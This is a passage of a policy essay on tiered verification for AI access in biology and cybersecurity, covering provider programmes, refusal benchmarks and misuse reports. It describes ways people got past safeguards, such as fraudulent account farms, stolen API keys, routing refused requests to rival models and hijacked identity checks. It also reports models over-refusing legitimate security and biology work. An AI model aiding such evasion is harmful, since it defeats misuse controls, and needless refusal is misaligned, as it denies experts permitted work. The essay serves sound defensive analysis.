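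NTI's framework gives her more options. Her membership of a relevant group can count as an affiliation, and her past publications show that she belongs to the scientific community. She could therefore use level 3 tools through an API, and might be able to download them after a video call. At level 4 she could still qualify for API access, but download access would be difficult to get without a funded or supervised project.

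### A malicious insider

Suppose a virologist who develops influenza vaccines at a trusted university secretly wants to cause harm. The university truthfully confirms his job and project. Screening flags some of his results, but the reviewer sees that they fit vaccine research. If he works slowly and stays close to his stated project, monitoring may find nothing unusual either.

The second and third layers help less against an insider the more closely his official work matches what he secretly wants. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves this problem, and that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. The scheme works best against people with no institution and against insiders whose requests are unrelated to their jobs.

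A provider can make misuse by an insider harder by approving a project instead of a person. If the virologist's approval covers only one vaccine against one strain, it excludes more of what he might want to do. But honest scientists then have to ask again whenever an unexpected result takes their work beyond the approved project.

Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* covers a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had stopped multiple scientists who were using its models in work that could lead to biological weapons, and described five cases. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* says the users hid their location and the purpose of their work. One connected from an unsupported region through US-based servers, using an automatically generated account. Other requests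 came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

Institutional vouching might have stopped the automatically generated account, since no trusted university would have vouched for it. It would do less against a scientist whose institution approves of the harmful work, because that institution would vouch for him. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic acted on a pattern of activity, and that a single biology request can look legitimate. The cases therefore support monitoring after access more than they support any particular check before it.

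### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has two main access routes for biologists. One relaxes the safeguards on its general models, and the other provides specialized models called GPT-Rosalind. Both have a predecessor in the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gave select institutions with service agreements more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but no help with weaponization.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for access to the general models. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a property company seeking help with virology should be refused even if its documents are valid. Permitted work includes developing medicines and vaccines, public health, analysing biological data, and supervised teaching.

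The applicant then makes a series of attestations, or formal statements, on the organization's behalf. They cover:

- misconduct policies and ways to report problems, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls on insider risk, such as regular reviews of who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who is responsible for responding to insider threats and overseeing use of the programme

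These duties are meant to guard against the malicious virologist by having someone who knows his work watch him. But the organization vouches for its own controls, and in a laboratory of five people the named overseer may be the one who most needs to be watched.

The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorized access, misuse or breach of the terms. Requiring it to report suspicions is sensible when the harm may be impossible to undo. The organization also agrees to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties if someone uses the organization's access in violation of the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law prohibits them from making such a promise.

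The two duties create conflicting incentives. Liability gives an organization a reason to supervise its staff, but it also discourages the organization from reporting problems. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, and the report could become evidence in a claim. Unlike banking law, OpenAI's terms don't protect reports made in good faith. A laboratory with a doubtful case might therefore be tempted to decide that it had no real suspicion to report.

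GPT-Rosalind is for organizations that want more capable help with biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI said it would judge applicants on whether their research had a clear public benefit, whether they had good governance and safety oversight, and whether they could restrict access to approved users in a secure setting. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11.

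A test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics gives some idea of what scientists lose when they are denied access. The model predicted how unpublished RNA sequences would behave, and OpenAI compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts by the model ranked above the 95th percentile. Taking the best of ten overstates how well the model usually performs, but a laboratory that could quickly test ten predictions might still find them valuable.

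OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research supports frontier work, and a limited set of organizations in that tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review.

OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, although Research users have the more powerful models. This makes sense if OpenAI uses monitoring to make up for lighter vetting. But it also means that OpenAI monitors less closely, and relies more on the institution, where a malicious insider could do the most damage.

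An authorized member of the organization submits the application, and a verified owner or administrator later accepts the terms and activates access. The organization then decides which of its approved users can select the model. Approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to the rest of its university, so a university address isn't enough to get access. Laboratories at US universities without an institutional contract can apply through their lead scientist under a separate academic plan. A similar laboratory in Brazil can't use that plan, so it can benefit from the worldwide opening only if it or its university has a suitable business agreement.

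The independent biologist cannot join either programme directly. A laboratory might add her to its project, but OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to internal work by authorized personnel and forbids sharing credentials. The laboratory would need to confirm with OpenAI that she counts as authorized personnel.

### Anthropic's life-sciences programme

Anthropic first dealt with risky biology requests by sending them to a weaker model. Its August 2026 paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that requests Anthropic considered dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, went from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5. The company acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised trusted access for biologists.

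Later that month, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life-sciences professionals access to its stronger Mythos models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. At the same time, it announced 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists. Applicants had to lead a research group at an academic or non-profit institution, and could then add other members of their laboratory. This simple form of vouching suits the subscriptions because they were low-risk, as biologists and chemists who held them still had to use the weaker Opus models for their research.

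The programme has since expanded beyond its first participants. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a small set of vetted organizations. Like its predecessor, Mythos 5.1 differs from the public Fable model only in its safeguards, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as designed to support security and life-sciences work. By late 2026, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations for both biology and cybersecurity through its verification programmes.

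If a developer uses one model with two sets of safeguards, a biologist who passes the review gets the full capability without waiting for a specialized version. But the public model contains the same knowledge, and only the safeguards keep unverified users from reaching it.

Feldman and colleagues suggest similar government involvement for the highest-risk models, with federal officials vetting researchers alongside their institutions. A government can check intelligence and criminal records that a university can't see. But foreign laboratories may find it harder to satisfy a US government review, however good their biosafety is.

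### Sorting requests with BioTIER

Even a well-run laboratory has no need for some information, so a programme must also decide what to withhold from verified users. BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, sorts requests by who should get an answer, much as Wybitul proposed with content categories. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorate-level knowledge, who checked them over three rounds until they agreed.

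| Group | Prompts | Unverified public | Verified researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the highest-risk information | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research: legitimate work that someone could exploit | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Related biology: harmless questions, some close to risky topics | 144 | Answer | Answer |

Verifying a user's identity changes the right answer only for the middle group of requests, such as questions about dual-use research. A vaccine researcher's credentials may justify answering such a question, but not helping to make a weapon.

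SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10 percent of the 398 prompts that a model should refuse when a member of the public sends them, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Every open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability, so a person refused by a careful provider may soon find a permissive alternative.

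The models did much better on harmless questions. Many answered all 144, and the worst answered 75 percent. The questions that cautious models wrongly refused were usually close to a dangerous topic. This suggests that developers can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing all of biology if they draw the boundary more carefully. Google apparently did so with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 percent during the study, and its answers to harmless ones did not get worse.

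GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, covers tests from April to July 2026 and warns against comparing models tested on different days. A provider that sets its access tiers after one test could find a few months later that its public model answers questions it had reserved for verified researchers.

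The test used single English prompts, without jailbreaks or longer conversations, so a determined attacker might get more out of a model than the scores imply. But an answer that counts as a failure may give little practical help. *BioTIER* therefore treats the rate of answers as an upper limit on access to dangerous information, not as a measure of how much closer a user has come to causing harm.

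Developers have begun to report their own models' scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a refusal rate of 64.6 percent, the second highest of the 13 models compared. Beam still answered about 141 of the 398 prompts. The report notes that a high refusal rate doesn't show how much refusals hinder legitimate biologists.

A refusal rate can hide whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) addresses this with 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set request the same task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use biological target. A model that refuses only the 47 dual-use prompts has the same refusal rate as one that refuses only the 47 benign prompts, but only the first has useful safeguards.

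BioTIER tests what models tell the general public, so its scores don't show whether a trusted-access programme works. To check that, a provider could run the benchmark again from a verified researcher's account. The model should still refuse the 249 highest-risk prompts but answer the other 293. If it refused most of those 293, scientists would have gone through vetting for little benefit. Answering the highest-risk prompts would give verified users information that SecureBio thinks nobody should get.

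### Restricting the data

Access checks do nothing once anyone can download a capable model. In *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed acting earlier, by restricting some of the data developers use to train biological models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* explains that their Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels and add controls as data becomes more useful for dangerous capabilities.

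Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training, which is some evidence that restricting data could work. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most biological data open and restrict mainly new data that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. During an outbreak, though, vaccine developers may need that data within days, so any check on who receives it would have to be quick enough not to delay them.

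## Whether graded verification reduces misuse

No provider appears to have published a trial in which some users faced graded checks and similar users didn't. The case for these programmes is therefore an argument, and it depends on four premises:

1. Providers can confine the most dangerous uses to gated tiers.
2. Checks burden misusers more than legitimate users.
3. Approved access stays with the people who passed the review.
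4. What remains open to everyone isn't dangerous enough to defeat the purpose.

If any of these is false, honest users may go through the checks for little benefit.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures on how many applicants each tier accepts and refuses, or how many accepted users later misuse their access. Those figures would settle much of the question of whether graded verification reduces misuse.

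### Confining the most dangerous uses

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They ranged from Russian espionage to research that could support biological weapons. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are generally available. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos.

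In two cases, safeguards seem to have pushed people towards weaker models. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills. They gave up and turned to an older Opus model and a rival company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

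This record is weaker evidence than it seems. The public had Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the period, and Mythos was never open to the public. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, and it chose the most notable cases. It also doesn't say in its overview whether any of the accounts were in the Cyber Verification Program, which already relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. The cases are some evidence that strong safeguards work, but they provide little evidence about whether vetting works.

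People can also do a lot of harm without the restricted models. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic says AI is dangerous less because it creates new exploits than because it helps at every stage of an attack. Much of that help is ordinary programming, such as writing tools and sorting data, which a provider can't restrict without restricting software development.

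A defender of the programmes can reply that verification only has to restrict what the stronger models add. This argument holds up fairly well for biology, where the bird-flu researcher got much less help than a stronger model could have given. It holds up less well for hacking, because the general models were already enough to break into 14 organizations. Providers can probably limit specialist help, such as writing advanced exploits, to verified users, but they probably can't limit most of what makes an attack succeed.

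### Who bears the burden

Identity verification burdens attackers, who need a new identity after every ban, more than honest users, who verify once. Providers can widen this difference by checking only suspicious accounts. For example, Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

However, organized groups have coped with bans easily. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means training weaker models on its answers. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each, so no single account had to stand out. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

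The accounts most often came through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, where Anthropic then strengthened its checks. This is a problem for trusted access, because an easier route for a deserving group also attracts people who pretend to belong to it.

The stronger checks didn't stop the copying. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, nearly ten times the total it had reported in February. After Anthropic banned the operators' first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they moved to a second. Nobody knows how much copying there would have been without the checks.

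Neither report says how many of these accounts had passed a document check, so the evidence mostly concerns lighter checks. Copying a model also takes thousands of accounts, so the price of each one matters. Someone who wants a single exploit needs only one account and can afford to spend much more on it. Higher tiers also require an accreditation or a record of professional work, which nobody can buy in bulk. The premise is therefore most plausible for bulk misuse and for tiers that require evidence of a person's work, and least plausible for a lone attacker facing only a document check.

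Organized criminals can get past even a document check. According to Anthropic, one group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions.

Honest users are at a disadvantage because they have only one identity to offer, while someone who buys identities can try another after a refusal. Some honest people lack the right documents, and those who do verify give up their anonymity and risk exposure in a data breach.

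Verification also delays legitimate users. On top of the delays in Red Team reviews, Anthropic makes customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval, while a criminal with a stolen key can start the same day.

### Keeping approved access where it belongs

A Russian-speaking criminal group tried to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model. Anthropic says every route failed.

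Contracts give customers another reason to guard their access. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity terms, as in its biology programme, a business is liable if someone uses the business's approved credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. This liability matters more to a bank than to a front company with no assets.

Stolen API keys are the main threat to the premise. The hacktivist used only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers for a month. People linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A thief gets the key's permissions, and the activity appears in the provider's records as the key owner's. Anthropic also says that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

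The programmes' sign-in rules partly address this. A key that expires after seven days would have ended a three-week theft at least two weeks sooner. But in another attack linked to ShinyHunters, intruders used one stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning such keys, as Anthropic does for its higher tiers, should therefore protect much better than replacing them weekly.

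Neither company appears to have reported an attack by an approved member of its cyber programme. The one account of a failure inside a programme is unconfirmed. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a newly approved user reports that Claude completed a request that the programme still prohibited. The lack of reported attacks is only partly reassuring, because a tester who sells a flaw found during authorized work leaves a chat log that looks like legitimate work.

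### What remains open to everyone

A misuser whom one provider refuses can turn to other models. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that open-weight models either have no constraints against helping attackers or have ones that users can easily remove. It also says that, by most assessments, China either already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. When OpenAI started its pilot, it predicted in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

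The platform that relayed life scientists' requests from unsupported regions automatically sent anything Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Verification by one provider therefore does little to reduce misuse if a competitor offers a similar model without it. Anthropic banned the platform in May 2026, but its developers regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

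The best reply is that even a short delay can be valuable. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. They estimate that open-weight models trail the leading models by about eight months. Suppose a software company uses a restricted model to find a flaw in hospital records software in January, and an open-weight model can find the same flaw in September. If hospitals install the fix by June, the restriction has protected them. If they take until the following spring, attackers have several months to use the flaw.

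Whether graded verification reduces misuse therefore depends as much on defenders as on attackers. A programme that makes hospitals and their security testers wait for access wastes some of the time gained by delaying attackers. Delay helps less in biology, because weaknesses in the human body can't be patched like those in software. It would still be useful if governments used the time to work on vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders.

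### Nineteen misusers and 5,000 false alarms

Even if all four premises were true, a provider would still have to pick out a few misusers from a large number of legitimate applicants. Suppose 20 misusers and 100,000 legitimate users apply for a function, and the provider's review catches 95 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the legitimate users. It would flag 19 misusers and 5,000 legitimate users, so only about one in 264 flagged applicants would be a misuser.

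The poor result comes from the rarity of misusers, even though a review with those error rates sounds accurate. For half of the flagged applicants to be misusers, the provider would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.02 percent.

If the provider refuses everyone it flags, and each honest user would have gained $500, honest users lose $2.5 million in total so that 19 misusers can be stopped. That is about $132,000 per misuser, which is worthwhile if they would have attacked hospitals but not if they would have sent spam. The provider could instead have staff examine each flagged case. At two hours each, that would take about 10,000 hours, or five people working full-time for a year.

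Narrowing the function helps most, as it does in the cost formula. If only 1,000 legitimate users need the function, the same review flags 50 of them along with the 19 misusers, so misusers make up more than a quarter of the 69 flagged applicants. Staff could examine that many cases carefully in about a month.

Suspecting people because of where they work also produces false alarms. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

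#### The one who gets through

The review in this example misses one misuser in 20. If that one is a professional who would do $10 million of harm, and the other 19 are amateurs who would each do $100,000, the review catches 95 percent of misusers but prevents only 16 percent of the harm.

Skilled attackers may well be the most likely to pass, because programmes for security work ask for evidence of skill. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. An independent researcher might cite paid bounties like these to describe her work to Anthropic or OpenAI. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers included a computing student who had interned at one security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

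Evidence of skill is still useful, since most people who have it are honest and most amateurs can't produce it. But a provider that judges its review by how many suspicious applicants it turns away could believe the review is working while the few skilled applicants who intend harm pass.

#### When the check itself fails

A fault in verification can affect people who have already passed. In August 2026, OpenAI removed access from some individual members of Daybreak Blue after correcting what it called a technical issue in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise approval.

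Some users described losing access on OpenAI's user forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One wrote that they had used Blue for more than a month without trouble, lost it without warning, and reapplied as support staff advised. The new check found them ineligible, and staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Two other users reported losing access similarly. These are the users' own accounts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many people the fault affected.

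OpenAI also hasn't said what the fault was. If the fault had let in people who should have failed verification, OpenAI was right to remove them, but the tier had been less selective than OpenAI believed for weeks. If it hadn't, OpenAI took access away from legitimate defenders. The same person passed one month and failed the next, and no one outside OpenAI can tell which result was correct.

### More precise classifiers

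The main alternative to checking more people is to make safeguard classifiers more precise, so that they interrupt fewer honest users. Anthropic's experience with Fable in 2026 is a good test of how much this approach can achieve.

When it released Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The burden on security workers was much heavier. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said the model refused anything even loosely connected to security, including reading a blog post, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic also lost some goodwill because of the interruptions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said they were part of the reason users wanted to rely less on Claude, according to Axios'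 *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The number of false alarms first rose and then fell:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| July | New cyber classifier when Fable 5 returned | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| August | New biology safeguards | About 85 percent fewer switches to a weaker model after biology questions, in testing |
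| September | New cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1 | About 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |

These are large improvements, but better detection accounts for only part of them. The 60 percent cut comes partly from a change of policy, because Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 wasn't supposed to do. Anthropic also measured the cut against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which had become stricter in July. If the July classifier raised interventions from 100 to 150, for example, a 60 percent cut would bring them down to 60, or 40 percent below the June level.

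The 85 percent cut applies mainly to medical questions and elementary biology. Someone asking about lab results now rarely triggers the safeguards, but requests for life-sciences research still go to a weaker model. Fable 5.1 also still sends penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus. Users whose requests were easiest to recognize as harmless gained the most, while professionals whose work resembles an attack still need verification.

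A classifier also needs to catch misuse, since one that never intervened would have no false alarms. Anthropic says that neither its own tests nor outside testers found a critical way around the new cyber safeguards, but it gives no figure for how much real misuse the safeguards miss.

Classifiers can't resolve the hardest requests. Anthropic's misuse report describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for stated therapeutic purposes. Its biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that in such fields a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, and that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it runs such a programme, but the reasoning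 holds, since even a very good classifier can't tell apart two senders of the same request.

Precision is most useful for reducing the number of people who need checking. If better classifiers send only 15,000 of the 100,000 legitimate users to verification, the same review wrongly flags 750 of them instead of 5,000. The provider can then handle each case more carefully.

Anthropic has also tried restricting what users receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a user steer the model towards harm. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to have Mythos scan their own code and suggest fixes, but they cannot prompt it themselves. A hospital could benefit from the stronger model this way without joining a verification programme. A list of flaws is also useful to an attacker,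 so the provider still needs some assurance that the customer owns the code.

### Who should decide

OpenAI and Anthropic currently choose whom to admit, sometimes together with the US government. In a paper for the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, four Comcast employees argue that private companies shouldn't make this choice alone, however good their intentions. They want public rules for what they call Responsible Advanced Access.

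Their model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it. Before this practice existed, some researchers published flaws immediately, some companies denied them, and researchers could face legal threats for reporting them. With shared rules, both sides knew what to expect from each other, and legal protection for researchers followed.

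The paper gives three reasons for doing the same with AI. No single company knows what software every power grid and phone network depends on, so it will leave gaps. Firms that a provider leaves out have to guess why, while competitors with access gain an advantage. And if developers release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, the hurry may slow everyone down. A public framework would therefore say:

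- who is eligible and how to apply
- what participants must do in return, such as sharing what they learn
- in what order organizations get access
- who coordinates the process
- what counts as misuse and what the penalties are

Comcast has a stake in whether graded verification reduces misuse. The paper proposes giving priority to organizations whose failure would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and a large communications company has a good claim to be one. An independent researcher would gain much less from that rule, although she would at least know whether she had priority.

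The providers have reasons for keeping some discretion, but they disagree about how to use it. Anthropic began with a small group so that companies behind the most important software could fix flaws in it before attackers had similar models. OpenAI argued in its cybersecurity action plan against limiting access to very few partners, because attackers won't wait and criminals will use whatever tools they can get. It would rather equip trusted defenders widely and quickly. Both companies also release models every few weeks, and a public body might take longer than that to agree on a rule.

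Those are good reasons to let a provider act quickly, especially when it needs to cut off an account that seems to be preparing an attack, but they don't justify making honest applicants guess what the provider requires. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from penetration-testing firms, and knowing that a firm needs an accreditation doesn't help an impostor much, because the accreditation is still hard to get. A provider could publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and report its error rates while keeping secret how its reviewers spot forged evidence.

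Ee and Kraprayoon think the debate over who should get access leaves out most of the problem. They accept that restricting access gains time, but say it also delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder for outsiders to check, and divides organizations into those with the best AI and those without. Even an organization that gets access may not benefit. A hospital, for example, needs staff who can supervise the model, test the fixes and install them without interrupting care.

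One proposal is for a government-backed programme on the scale of the US effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. It would first choose defenders to help, either those that serve many others or those where an attack would do the most damage. It would then pay to turn models into tools that work in a hospital or a water plant, and send engineers to help install them. A US health agency's programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

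The proposals solve different problems. Public rules would help the eight-person testing firm, which has the skills but needs to know why a provider turned it down. They would do little for a hospital that qualifies for access but has nobody to run the model.
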